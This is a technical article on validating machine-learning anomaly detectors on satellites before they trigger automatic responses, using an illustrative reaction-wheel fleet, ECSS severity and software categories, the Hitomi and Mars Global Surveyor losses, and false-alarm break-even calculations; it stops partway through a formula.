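# Validating machine-learning anomaly detection on satellites before it triggers automatic responses

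## How satellites detect faults and respond to them

Anomaly detection on satellites is the automatic search of a spacecraft's measurements for signs that part of it has stopped working properly. Engineers have traditionally used fixed limits, which set off an alarm when a temperature or current leaves its allowed range. Several operators have now added machine-learning software, which learns from past data how a healthy satellite behaves and flags departures from that pattern. An engineer can review the flag and decide what to do, or the flag can trigger an automatic response, such as a switch to spare equipment or a thruster firing, without a person approving it each time. Automatic responses help when a fault develops faster than people can react, but they also allow a software mistake to cause a physical action on the satellite. Validation tests whether such mistakes are rare and mild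 enough to accept.

### Telemetry, telecommands and ground contact

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and status reports that a satellite records about itself and sends to the ground, such as temperatures, voltages, motor currents, instrument operating modes and error counters. A satellite can have more of these parameters than any control team can watch. In *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM*, Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025) report 46,000 routine parameters for Sentinel-3, an Earth-observation mission that their organisation, EUMETSAT, helps to run. In *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*, Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues (2025) report about 80,000 for each of the two GRACE Follow-On satellites, which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) operates.

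Operators send instructions to a satellite as telecommands, which it can execute on arrival or store until a set time or condition. Stored telecommands let the satellite react while nobody is in contact with it. Telecommands also make telemetry harder to interpret. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) notes that they often coincide with abrupt changes in the data that are nominal, meaning normal and expected. A planned manoeuvre or an eclipse can cause a dramatic change in telemetry, known as a rare nominal event, without anything being wrong.

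A satellite in low orbit stays in view of any one ground station for roughly ten minutes at a time and records its telemetry between these passes. Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, give the delay of ground-based detection as seconds for low orbits and hours for deep space, and longer when the spacecraft is out of sight of a station. Limited bandwidth can also hide faults, since operators may thin out the data before transmission and lose a faint symptom. Whether these limits matter depends on the time to damage, which runs from the first sign of a fault until the harm can no longer be prevented. A battery that loses capacity over two years leaves operators plenty of time to respond, but some faults in the system that points the satellite need a response before the next pass.

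### One fault, from sensor to recovery

Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the set of functions that detect a fault, locate it and restore a safe or working state. Rosa, Radu and Girouart (2024), in *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe*, describe FDIR as the active-mitigation part of spacecraft health management.

The example here is an invented fleet of 500 satellites, and all its numbers are illustrative. Each satellite has four reaction wheels, which are heavy wheels spun by electric motors. When a motor speeds up its wheel, the satellite turns the opposite way, so a set of wheels can point the satellite without using propellant. Three wheels give full control, and the fourth is a spare. On one satellite, the bearing of wheel 2 begins to wear.

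As friction rises, the motor draws more current to hold the same speed, 0.5 amperes instead of 0.4, and the wheel housing warms slightly. The sensors detect both changes.

Koch, Krstova and colleagues write in *On-Board Anomaly Detection on a Flight-Ready System* that the most common way to detect faults is to check whether a reading has crossed a design limit, which engineers call an out-of-limits event. Suppose the limit for wheel current is 0.9 amperes. Wheel 2 is well below it, so the check won't flag the wheel until the bearing is much worse.

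When a reading crosses the limit, the software normally waits for confirmation, because a single high value may be noise. For example, it raises the alarm only if the reading stays high for 30 seconds. A longer confirmation time prevents more false alarms but delays every genuine one.

Isolation means working out which component is at fault. High current in wheel 2 could come from the bearing, the drive electronics or a faulty current sensor on a working wheel. Engineers also use the word for cutting the suspect unit off from the rest of the satellite, which the software should do only after identifying the unit.

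Responses usually follow a hierarchy that starts with the most local remedy: restarting a unit, switching to its spare, switching to the backup computer and, at the top, entering safe mode. In safe mode, the satellite maintains power, temperature and communication but suspends its mission. For wheel 2, the satellite could alert the ground and change nothing, switch to the spare wheel, enter safe mode, or control its attitude (the direction it points) with thrusters, which burn irreplaceable propellant.

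The satellite then executes the response by running stored telecommands in the right order, for example spinning up the spare before powering off wheel 2. Recovery, the return to normal service, may happen on board or may wait for people. Thales Alenia Space's *FDIR variability and impact on avionics* (2011) describes Proteus, a satellite design shared by five missions, which detected and isolated faults on board but left recovery to the ground. The designers wanted the satellite to reach a safe state whenever there was a problem, but also to be robust to spurious events so that the mission stayed available. These two aims are in tension whether or not the satellite uses machine learning.

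### What fixed limits miss

A fixed limit has to allow every value a healthy satellite produces, so a fault that stays within that range raises no alarm. Koch and colleagues describe a satellite on which temperatures rose steeply across the payload while each stayed within its limits. The combination of components heating up and the speed of the rise were both unlike normal operation, but the FDIR checked neither. The episode ended in a corona discharge (an electrical breakdown) that seriously damaged the payload antenna.

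Limit checks also miss slower changes. Trollope and colleagues show a Sentinel-3 parameter whose average dropped while its minimum and maximum stayed the same, a change that is hard to spot with limits but that a learned detector found easily. They also describe a thermistor, a temperature sensor, on the outside of Sentinel-3A that began to give odd readings in November 2020. A detector applied to the data flags the change from that month, but it isn't obvious to the eye until 16 May 2022.

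The EUMETSAT team doubts that this apparent eighteen-month lead would have existed in practice. The readings soon returned to their usual seasonal range, so an engineer would probably have dismissed the alarm. The engineer might also have added the odd values to the detector's examples of normal behaviour, which would have hidden the next ones. The cause was a loose thermistor, so an automatic response to the temperature readings would have acted on a part of the satellite that had no fault.

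Catching faults that fixed limits miss does not always require machine learning. Trollope and colleagues suggest applying ordinary limits to the average and spread of a measurement over each orbit, which a satellite can compute for itself. They expect this to provide much of the benefit of machine learning with far less computation. For the invented fleet, a learned detector has to outperform the obvious alternative, a limit on average current at a given speed.

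### How a learned detector works

For validation, a detector consists of the machine-learning model, its threshold and any later processing, which together decide whether telemetry is anomalous. Most detectors estimate what normal telemetry would look like, measure how much the real telemetry differs from that estimate, and raise an alarm if the difference is too large.

One way to get the estimate is to have a model forecast the next values from recent ones, as in the best-performing method of Goetze and colleagues. For wheel 2, the model would take the recent speed, temperature and current and forecast a current of 0.4 amperes. The sensor measures 0.5 amperes. The wheel draws that much every day at higher speeds, so the value is normal on its own, but it is too high for this speed.

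The other way is to reconstruct. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, built a detector of this kind with reaction-wheel telemetry from a European Space Agency (ESA) Earth-observation mission. There are four wheels with four measurements each, which makes 16 channels, and the detector takes them in windows of 16 consecutive samples. An autoencoder, a neural network that encodes its input and then rebuilds it, learned from about 850,000 normal windows to reproduce them closely. An unfamiliar window comes back with larger errors. With $x_i$ for the real values, $\hat{x}_i$ for the estimates and $n$ for the number of values in the window, the score is essentially the mean squared error:

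$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

The detector raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds a threshold. Capelli and colleagues set theirs so that fewer than one normal window in a thousand would cross it. Their detector separated normal from faulty windows almost perfectly, but nearly all the faults were artificial ones the team had added to the data, and these were about as strong as the signal itself. A bearing that has just started to wear would change the signal much less.

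Simpler methods work the same way. One of the EUMETSAT detectors summarizes a parameter's values over each orbit by their minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. It treats these four numbers as a point in four dimensions and scores the orbit by that point's distance from the nearest points in the training data.

Anomaly detection depends on which data count as normal. DLR's system, ATHMoS, typically needs a year of telemetry per parameter to cover the seasons. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions from the second month of operation, with a score of about 0.70 out of 1 on a benchmark that weights precision (the share of alarms that correspond to real faults) above recall (the share of real faults that raise an alarm). Because satellites age, the model also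 needs retraining, which can lead it to treat a fault as normal. ATHMoS leaves high-priority anomalies out of its weekly retraining for this reason. Telemetry from a bearing that wears too slowly to become a high-priority anomaly could still enter the training data each week.

The anomaly score measures how unfamiliar behaviour is, not how harmful it is. Trollope and colleagues call a detector "paranoid" to the extent that it flags new behaviour that an expert would accept as normal. They consider such a detection mathematically correct, but it could still trigger an unnecessary thruster burn.

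### How a detector can be wrong

A false alarm is an alarm raised when no fault needs a response. The wheels on Sentinel-3 occasionally show spikes or short periods of higher friction in normal operation, and a detector that does not account for this would flag healthy wheels as faulty. Conventional FDIR also raises false alarms. Thales Alenia Space lists some caused by brief electrical disturbances in components, which led variously to a switch of equipment, the payload switching off, or a change of computer and safe mode.

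A missed fault is a real fault that raises no alarm, like the heating that ruined the antenna, or raises one too late for the response to help. It helps to separate late alarms from absent ones when looking for causes, because a late alarm shows that the detector did recognise the fault. If wheel 2 will seize 40 minutes after the first symptom and switching to the spare takes five, an alarm at minute 36 comes too late. Late alarms are easy to overlook when the output is a report. At EUMETSAT, one detector often recognised a change one orbit before the other, about 100 minutes on Sentinel-3. The team reasonably called the difference insignificant for weekly or monthly reading, but a delay that long would be too late to save wheel 2.

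Wrong isolation means that the detector correctly reports a fault but attributes it to the wrong component. Capelli and colleagues found this when they disturbed the data of one wheel at a time and tried to identify the wheel from the network's internal activity. They identified the right wheel for spikes and added noise. For offsets, steps and a further type of distortion, the result was strongly biased towards the first wheel, whichever one they had disturbed. On the example satellite, such a bias could cause the automatic response to switch off the healthy wheel 1, start the spare and leave the failing wheel 2 running. When wheel 2 then seizes, only two wheels are still turning, and control needs three.

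A single fault can also affect so many telemetry parameters that its origin is hard to find. When the cooling of one Sentinel-3 instrument stops, detectors pick up unusual temperatures all over the spacecraft. Even the wheel speeds can change, because gas escaping from the warming instrument pushes on the satellite. EUMETSAT therefore tells the detector which parameters influence which others. When one parameter is abnormal, the detector suppresses alarms on the parameters it influences. This helps people find the cause, but it relies on somebody having specified these relationships correctly beforehand.

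### Where the detector sits, and what is in use

Ground teams routinely use learned detectors as advisory tools. Since 2022, ATHMoS has checked archived data from the German radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X in daily batches, covering more than 1,000 parameters, and engineers review what it flags. EUMETSAT uses learned detectors in regular reports for several missions, for selected parameters. The French space agency's NOSTRADAMUS tool produces daily scores, and people investigate days with high scores, according to *Applying ML to Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (2023). A tool from the Aerospace Corporation and Google for large constellations is still a proof of concept, according to *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

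Machine-learning anomaly detection is routinely used only for slow tasks. Trollope and colleagues judge outlier detection unsuitable, at present, even for control-room alarms, where staff react within minutes to hours and unnecessary alarms would confuse them. Deep-learning detectors have a further problem because operators need to know the cause of an anomaly before they can act, and these models often give no explanation, according to *Explaining satellite anomalies*.

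A detector could also trigger automated procedures on the ground, where an alarm in the control centre would start a script that sends telecommands at the next contact. EUMETSAT has automated part of this process. When more than half of 13 attitude-control parameters look abnormal in the same orbit, its software logs a possible hit by debris or a micrometeorite. The log entry can trigger an automatic report, but the software doesn't send telecommands to the satellite. When run on past data, the method found all five suspected impacts on record from April 2019 to June 2024, plus nine other candidates with weaker signals. Those nine are useful for an engineer to review but would be a poor basis for automatic telecommands.

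Conventional FDIR routinely triggers actions on board satellites, while learned detectors are still being proposed and tested. ESA's *Fault detection, isolation and recovery* records a study of artificial intelligence for on-board FDIR that began in 2002. The French space agency has since tested a learned detector in orbit, in an experiment called SESAM on ESA's OPS-SAT. Helmsauer and colleagues report that the experiment's goal of quick on-board detection was difficult to achieve. As of May 2025, DLR planned to test ATHMoS on a small satellite, CAPTn-1, with launch in 2026 and evaluation in 2027.

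Other work has stayed on the ground. When Koch and colleagues moved their detectors to an evaluation board with flight-ready software, the antenna model's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.73, so desktop results do not automatically carry over. Voldrich, Luschykov and colleagues are working on a detector with telemetry from ESA's asteroid mission Hera, and list fitting it onto a LEON3 flight processor among the challenges (*Hera AI FDIR*, 2025). AI-based FDIR is still an open research topic in the material on ESA's *Savoir FDIR Handbook*.

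Neural networks have gone further in attitude control than in fault detection. In August 2026, Mediasat's *Военные США передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту* (2026) reported that the US Air Force Research Laboratory had let a neural network control a satellite's attitude in orbit. That is evidence that such software can run in a live control loop, but it doesn't show how often a detector would mistake a healthy wheel for a broken one.

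The hypothetical fleet's detector reads the current, speed and temperature of every wheel, and the operator can choose any of these arrangements. The detector could simply alert the ground, or a ground script could switch wheels at the next contact. But if wheel 2 will seize in 40 minutes and the next contact is 90 minutes away, only an onboard action would be in time, and the operator has to decide whether the detector may start one.

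## Working out what a wrong alarm would do

An operator can work out the consequences of a wrong alarm before building the detector. The analysis needs only a description of the detector's inputs and outputs and of the actions that follow an alarm. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends treating the learned part as a black box for this purpose. ESA, national space agencies and industry associations write common standards for space projects through ECSS, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization. Its software standards are written for conventional programs, so the handbook offers guidance for learned ones.

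Working out the consequences of a wrong alarm comes first because they determine which errors the accuracy tests have to look for. In one of the handbook's examples, a lunar lander uses learned software to estimate its distance to the surface, and that estimate determines when the engines fire. If they fire too late, the lander crashes, whereas firing too early burns extra fuel but still allows a landing if there is enough in reserve. An accuracy score that counts the two mistakes equally would hide this difference.

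### A failure table for the wheel detector

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a table of the ways each function can fail and the effects of each failure, both local and system-wide. According to the handbook, a learned function can fail to run, give a wrong result, or give its result at the wrong time. For the wheel detector, this means a missed fault, a false alarm, an alarm for the wrong component, or a late alarm. Bad input can cause any of these. If a software update changes the unit for motor current from amperes to milliamperes, the detector receives 400 instead of 0.4 and may flag every wheel in the fleet.

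Each row of the table also needs a severity level. ECSS's *Dependability* (2017), a standard for all European space projects, defines four. Level 1 is catastrophic and includes loss of life. Level 2 is critical and includes loss of the mission. Level 3 is major degradation of the mission, and level 4 is minor degradation or any other effect. The analyst has to base the level on the worst potential consequence, as if the satellite had no backup.

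The table below uses illustrative numbers for the worn bearing in wheel 2. As before, the wheel seizes 40 minutes after the first symptom, a switch to the spare takes five minutes, and the next ground contact is at minute 90. After the seizure, the satellite begins to turn, its solar panels lose the Sun, and the battery is flat 45 minutes later, at minute 85. Safe mode starts within two minutes and thruster control within one, and neither needs the wheels. Safe mode controls the satellite with magnetic coils, which push against the Earth's magnetic field.

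A false alarm has no fault to start the clock, so its time to damage runs from the start of the response.

| Detector error | Response | Effect on the satellite | Can it be undone? | Time to damage | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Alert the ground | None; engineers examine a healthy wheel | Nothing to undo | None | 4 |
| False alarm | Switch to spare wheel | Healthy wheel 2 stops and the spare takes its place | Yes, by telecommand | None, unless another wheel fails first | 4 |
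| False alarm | Safe mode | The mission stops until engineers restart it | Yes, except for the lost service | Service stops at once | 4 |
| False alarm | Thruster control | Propellant burns for no purpose | No | Begins with the first firing | 3 |
| Missed fault | None starts | Wheel 2 seizes and the satellite loses the Sun | No | 40 minutes to seizure, 85 to a flat battery | 2 |
| Late alarm (minute 36) | Alert the ground | As for a missed fault | No | 4 minutes left before seizure | 2 |
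| Late alarm (minute 36) | Switch to spare wheel | Wheel 2 seizes before the spare is ready | Partly; the spare may still regain control | 4 minutes left, but the switch needs 5 | 2 |
| Late alarm (minute 36) | Safe mode | The coils take over in time; the mission stops | Yes, after a switch to the spare | 4 minutes left, and safe mode needs 2 | 4 |
| Late alarm (minute 36) | Thruster control | The thrusters take over in time and burn propellant | No | 4 minutes left, and the thrusters need 1 | 3 |
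| Wrong component | Alert the ground | Engineers suspect wheel 1 while wheel 2 seizes | No | 40 minutes to seizure | 2 |
| Wrong component | Switch to spare wheel | Healthy wheel 1 stops, then wheel 2 seizes | Partly; wheel 1 still works and can restart | 40 minutes to seizure | 2 |
| Wrong component | Safe mode | The mission stops; engineers may later restart it with wheel 2 | Yes | None until wheel 2 is back in use | 4 |
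| Wrong component | Thruster control | The thrusters hold the satellite steady and burn propellant | No | Begins with the first firing | 3 |

The harm from a false alarm depends almost entirely on the response it triggers. The same mistake wastes some engineering time in one row and part of the satellite's remaining life in another. The operator can assign a value to the harm in each row when it sets its error limits.

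The response also determines how late an alarm can come and still be useful. The alarm at minute 36, for example, leaves time for safe mode. An alarm for the wrong wheel is most dangerous when the response acts on that wheel alone. Safe mode and thruster control work whichever wheel the detector flags, at least until engineers put the satellite back into service.

If the detector could only send an alert, the alert would reach the ground five minutes after the battery had run flat. The operator has to weigh that loss against the harm in the false-alarm rows, which would not occur if the detector could not trigger responses itself.

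### When a response can be undone

Engineers can reverse a wheel switch by telecommand if the satellite still has power, its antenna still points at the Earth, and wheel 2 survives being stopped and restarted. The onboard software must also allow the restart, and it may block it if it has marked wheel 2 as failed.

Firing a thruster is irreversible because the propellant it uses cannot be recovered. A second firing can cancel the first one's effect on the satellite's motion, but it uses more propellant. Entering safe mode is easier to reverse, but not completely, because the satellite can return to work but cannot make the observations it missed.

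The harm a reversible action can do also depends on the satellite's condition until somebody reverses it. After a false alarm on wheel 2, the satellite has no spare wheel for the 90 minutes until the next contact. If the detector then raises a false alarm on wheel 1 as well, the software can't switch wheels and has to move on to safe mode or the thrusters. Two errors from the mildest rows of the table can therefore cause a more serious response together than either would alone.

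An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss such combinations. ECSS therefore also requires fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. The standard lists inadvertent activation of a function among the outcomes to analyse, and an automatic response to a false alarm is an inadvertent activation.

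### From severity to software category

The severity levels determine how strictly a project has to develop and check its software. Under the dependability standard, the analyst first gives each function a criticality from I to IV, according to the most severe consequence of its failure. The software that carries out the function then gets a category from A, the strictest, to D.

| Severity level | Typical consequence | Function criticality | Software category without a backup | Software category with an accepted backup |
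|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Loss of life | I | A | B |
| 2, critical | Loss of mission | II | B | C |
| 3, major | Major mission degradation | III | C | D |
| 4, minor or negligible | Minor mission degradation | IV | D | D |

The analyst ignores backups when choosing the severity and the function criticality, and considers them only when choosing the software category. ECSS calls such a backup a compensating provision. It can be hardware, another program or an operational procedure, as long as it prevents the failure caused by the software or limits the consequences. One provision lowers the category by one step, and adding more does not lower it further.

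The standard allows this reduction only if the project demonstrates that the provision works in all conditions, leaving aside failures of the provision itself, and has enough time to act in every situation. Any software in the provision takes the category that matches the consequences it prevents. A program that protects against the loss of the mission is therefore category B, even though its presence moves the detector down to C. The strict development work moves from the detector to this program, which is worthwhile if the program is much simpler than a neural network.

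The standard forbids using the estimated likelihood of a software failure to set the detector's category, on the grounds that nobody can assess software functions quantitatively. A team that measures one false alarm in ten thousand satellite-years can use that rate to decide whether to use the detector, but not to lower its category.

ECSS's *Software product assurance* (2025) adapts its requirements to the category. It applies to ground equipment as well as spacecraft, so moving the automatic response from the satellite to a control-centre script does not by itself avoid the classification.

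### The category of the wheel detector

Suppose the operator relies on the detector alone to protect the satellite against a seized wheel, and the automatic response is to switch wheels. The worst rows of the table are level 2, so the function has criticality II and the detector is category B. A valid compensating provision would lower the detector to category C.

An operational procedure in which engineers check every wheel switch at the next contact and correct mistakes would not always be fast enough, so the detector stays in category B. The procedure works for a false alarm, since a healthy satellite can wait. If the detector blames the wrong wheel, however, the battery is flat at minute 85, and the engineers cannot respond until minute 90. An additional ground station that guaranteed contact at least every 60 minutes could change the result without changing the detector.

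A conventional onboard rule would be quicker. If the satellite turns faster than a set rate, the rule could start the magnetic-coil safe mode within two minutes, with 43 minutes of battery left after the seizure. If the operator can show this in all conditions, the detector becomes category C and the rule category B. The operator also has to identify everything the two programs share, because a rule that runs on the same computer as the detector may stop working if the detector overloads that computer.

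A second neural network would be a poor backup because two models trained on the same telemetry may fail on the same unfamiliar data. The ECSS handbook advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". It recommends putting conventional rules around the learned software, an arrangement known as a safety cage.

The category also depends on how the operator divides work between the detector and conventional software. If conventional software protects the satellite and the detector only reports early wear to engineers, the detector's function has criticality IV and its category is D. Under the standard, the operator may divide the work this way, but leaving the division incomplete can make the category stricter than necessary. The low category applies only while the detector is advisory, because once an alarm can start a response by itself, the analyst has to include what that response could do.

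The machine-learning handbook covers every category except A. A wheel detector would fall into category A if its failure could have catastrophic consequences and nothing else could prevent them, for example on a satellite approaching a crewed station. If a backup could prevent them, the detector would be category B and the handbook would cover it. But a software backup would be category A, so under this guidance it could not be a learned program.

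The standard lists "loss of system" among the catastrophic safety consequences and "loss of mission" among the critical ones, and it requires the customer and supplier to agree on how they interpret these levels. If they decide that losing one satellite from the invented fleet is a loss of system, the detector's function moves up to criticality I.

The classification also depends on whether "the mission" means one satellite or all 500. Losing one in 500 barely affects the service, which would suggest level 4. But the satellites share the same detector, so the update that changed amperes to milliamperes could send all of them into safe mode within an hour. It makes sense to classify the loss of a single satellite at satellite level and add separate rows for errors that affect the whole fleet.

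### Hitomi: a rotation that did not exist

Official investigations of two lost spacecraft describe in detail how automatic responses can go wrong. In both cases, conventional software acted on a wrong conclusion about the spacecraft's condition. Neither spacecraft used machine learning.

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite, broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, reconstructs the events from telemetry and fills the gaps with simulations. All times below are Japanese time.

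Hitomi calculated its attitude from two instruments. A rotation sensor measured how fast the satellite was turning, with a slight error that added up over time. A star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, measured the attitude directly. The software compared the two, estimated the rotation sensor's error and subtracted it.

At about 03:22 the satellite finished a planned turn towards a galaxy. After such turns, the software restarted its error estimate with settings that made it settle quickly, which left more time for observations. These settings also made the estimate jump at first, until star-tracker data brought it back down. At about 04:10 the estimate jumped, and the star tracker then lost its lock. JAXA thinks this happened because there were too few bright stars for the tracker's default settings. The estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour, so the software calculated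 that the satellite was rotating when it was not.

The star tracker was working again by 04:14, but the software ignored any reading that differed from the calculated attitude by more than one degree, a rule meant to filter out occasional noise. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the calculated attitude drifts that far in less than three minutes, so the software kept rejecting the correct measurement. In the terms of the wheel table, this was a wrong-component error, because the check found a real disagreement between two sources but discarded the correct one.

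The reaction wheels tried to stop the nonexistent rotation and instead set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees per hour. This slowly turned the solar panels away from the Sun.

Hitomi's fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) system missed the fault because it used the same faulty calculation to check the direction of the Sun. The satellite had a separate Sun sensor, but it measured accurately over only 20 degrees, while the satellite's normal operating range was 30. The designers left the sensor out of this check so that false alarms would not switch the satellite to safe mode unnecessarily.

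The designers had also considered an automatic alarm for a star tracker whose data stopped updating the calculation, but they left this task to ground staff as an operational procedure. Telemetry showed signs of the wrong attitude during each of the ground contacts that started at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. JAXA found that the project had not communicated the necessary operations well enough. The procedure could have worked during those three contacts, over a period of six hours. A project that relies on a procedure to lower a software category should therefore test whether its staff can carry it out.

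Meanwhile, momentum was building up in the wheels. Hitomi normally removed it with magnetic coils, but these did not work properly with the wrong attitude. By the last contact, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds against a limit of 120. They probably crossed the limit between 10:06 and 10:10, and the software responded as if wheel control had failed. The alarm was correct, since the momentum was too high, but the cause was an error in the attitude calculation.

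The response was a safe mode that used thrusters to stop the rotation and find the Sun. Its thruster settings had been wrong since 28 February. The satellite's weight distribution had changed when it extended a long structure carrying instruments, and an operator preparing new settings had left minus signs on numbers that should have been positive. Nobody had checked the new settings in the simulator. The wrong settings made the thrusters spin the satellite faster.

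JAXA calculated that the extended structure would fail at 90 to 125 degrees per second, depending on the axis, and the bases of the solar panels at 150. The satellite broke up at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after safe mode began. The thruster response destroyed it, whereas the original error had turned it slowly for six hours without breaking anything. After 28 February, this safe mode would have used the same settings whatever alarm started it, including a false one.

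### Mars Global Surveyor: a hot battery

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor on 2 November 2006, ten years after launch. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the probable cause to an attempt to correct a trivial inconsistency. Operators had entered an antenna setting with slightly different precision in two redundant control systems. When they tried to make the values match in June 2006, they wrote data to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the direction in which the main antenna would point in an emergency.

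Nothing happened for five months. On 2 November, a routine telecommand to move the panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software treated this as a jammed panel drive and put the spacecraft into contingency mode, its version of safe mode. Telemetry showed the drive moving freely on its backup controller, with no sign of immediate danger.

In contingency mode, the spacecraft turned to an angle that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. As the battery overheated, the power-management software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and ended its charging early on each later orbit. The other battery continued to charge, but not enough to run the whole spacecraft. Both were probably empty within 12 hours.

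The battery really was too hot, so the error was in the diagnosis, not the detection. Cutting the charge makes sense for an overcharged battery, but the Sun was heating this one, so the response removed power the spacecraft needed and left it in the sunlight. An anomaly detector that reports only an unusual battery temperature would leave the same ambiguity about the cause, and an accuracy test that measures only whether the detector flags anomalies would not reveal that ambiguity.

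The ground team could not correct the mistake because the corrupted setting had pointed the antenna away from the Earth. At the next scheduled contact, about two hours after the first alarms, the main receivers detected no normal signal. In principle, the team could have reversed both the turn and the restarted charge by telecommand, but the response had cut off contact with the spacecraft.

### Why safe mode is not always safe

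Entering safe mode is documented as having started the final sequence of damage on both Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor. However, operators tend to treat safe mode as the cautious choice when they are unsure what is wrong, and a false alarm that leads to it is only level 4 in the wheel table.

Bad settings played a part in both losses, but the Mars Global Surveyor board also identified a weakness in the design. According to NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the programmed safety response did not ensure that the spacecraft's orientation was thermally safe. The board recommended checking other spacecraft's contingency modes for the risk of overheating, and reviewing non-routine changes to stored data more thoroughly before operators upload them.

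Two losses are too few to estimate how often safe mode causes harm, but the ECSS severity level depends on the worst potential consequence, not its frequency. The operator of the wheel detector should therefore raise the safe-mode row for false alarms from level 4 to level 2, along with the safe-mode rows for late alarms and wrong components. Independent protection inside safe mode, such as a temperature check before the satellite holds a new orientation, can count as a compensating provision when the operator assigns the software category, but it does not lower the severity in the table.

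Switching to the spare wheel after a false alarm remains level 4, because the satellite keeps its normal orientation and contact with the ground. Safe mode changes the orientation, the power supply and often the equipment in use, and may rely on settings that nobody has used since launch. Before a detector can trigger safe mode, the operator needs to check that the satellite will still have sunlight on its panels, acceptable temperatures and a working radio link, and repeat the check whenever a stored setting changes.

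## Setting limits on false alarms and missed faults

The failure table shows how much harm each mistake could do, but not how often the operator can tolerate it. A detector may be worth having if it needlessly puts a satellite into safe mode once in ten years, but not if it does so every week. To find the limit, the operator has to express the harm of a needless response and the benefit of a useful one in the same unit, then estimate how often each will occur. For the invented fleet, the unit is one day of service from one satellite, and the figures are illustrative.

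### The break-even rule

Suppose the detector raises an alarm on wheel 2, and the probability that the wheel is really failing is $p$. If the satellite responds and the fault is real, the operator gains $B$, the loss that the response avoids. If the wheel is healthy, the operator loses $C$, the cost of a needless response. The average gain from responding is

$$pB-(1-p)C$$

Responding is worthwhile when this is greater than zero, which means that $p(B+C)$ must be greater than $C$, or

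$$p>\frac{C}{C+B}$$

If the benefit of a useful response, $B$, equals the loss from a needless one, $C$, more than half of the alarms must be right for automatic responses to be worthwhile. If $B$ is 50 times $C$, one correct alarm in 50 is enough.

Let $C$ be 2 for safe mode, because engineers need two days to return the satellite to work, and 20 for thruster control, because the propellant used would have kept the satellite working for 20 more days at the end of its life. If the satellite has 1,000 days of service left, and a wheel failure without a response from the detector destroys it in 5% of cases, then $B$ is 50. The failure table assumed that a missed fault would always end in the worst outcome, because severity levels ignore backups. $B$ is an average loss, so it has to account for the other protection on the satellite, which would usually prevent its destruction.

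Safe mode then breaks even at 2/52, or 3.8%, and thruster control at 20/70, or 28.6%. Here $B$ is the net saving, after subtracting the days lost to the response when the fault is real. If the 50 days were the saving before that subtraction, the thresholds would be 4% and 40%.

NASA engineers made a similar comparison for the Space Launch System, a rocket designed to carry astronauts. An abort trigger detects a dangerous failure and recommends that the crew capsule escape. *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection of a Launch Vehicle…* (Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson, 2014) calculates the probability that each trigger saves the crew on a given mission and subtracts the probability that a false alarm kills them, since any escape can go wrong. A false alarm also wastes a flight costing perhaps a billion dollars. The real probabilities are not public, and the paper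 demonstrates the method with fictitious ones.

### Why most alarms are false

The average of $p$ over many alarms is the detector's precision, which depends on how rare faults are as well as on how well the detector works.

The wheel detector checks each satellite once a minute, or 525,960 times a year. If the probability of a false alarm is one in a million per check, the detector raises 0.53 false alarms per satellite-year, or 263 a year across the 500 satellites. Real wheel faults occur 0.02 times per satellite-year, so the fleet has ten a year. With a recall of 80%, the detector catches eight of them, so only eight of its 271 alarms a year are real, a precision of 3%.

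The detector is therefore right in 999,999 of every million checks on healthy satellites, yet 97% of its alarms are false. Its 3% precision is below the 3.8% needed to justify safe mode. An alarm would justify only a response that wastes less than about 1.5 days when it isn't needed, which might include switching to the spare wheel.

Lo and colleagues state false alarms per mission and missed faults per failure, because a false alarm can happen at any time but a fault can be missed only when there is one. The operator also has to decide what counts as one alarm. A 20-minute disturbance affects 20 checks but should start only one response. *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2025) reports that spacecraft engineers wanted several disturbances with the same root cause to count as a single event. The one-in-a-million figure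 for the wheel detector likewise includes only checks that start a new alarm.

### What a confirmation rule gains

The operator could make the detector wait for confirmation over several checks, as conventional limits do. If this cut false alarms tenfold and lowered recall to 75%, precision would rise to about 22%.

| Per year, across 500 satellites | Without confirmation | With confirmation |
|---|---|---|
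| False alarms | 263 | 26.3 |
| Real faults caught in time | 8 | 7.5 |
| Precision | 3.0% | 22.2% |
| Days saved by catching faults | 400 | 375 |
| Days lost to needless safe modes | 526 | 53 |
| Net result with safe mode | 126 days lost | 322 days gained |
| Days lost to needless thruster control | 5,260 | 526 |
| Net result with thruster control | 4,860 days lost | 151 days lost |

The confirmed alarm justifies safe mode but not thruster control. The operator can turn the same calculation into a limit for the test team. With $\lambda$ for the rate of real faults and $r$ for recall, the highest tolerable rate of false alarms is

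$$f_{\max}=\lambda r\,\frac{B}{C}$$

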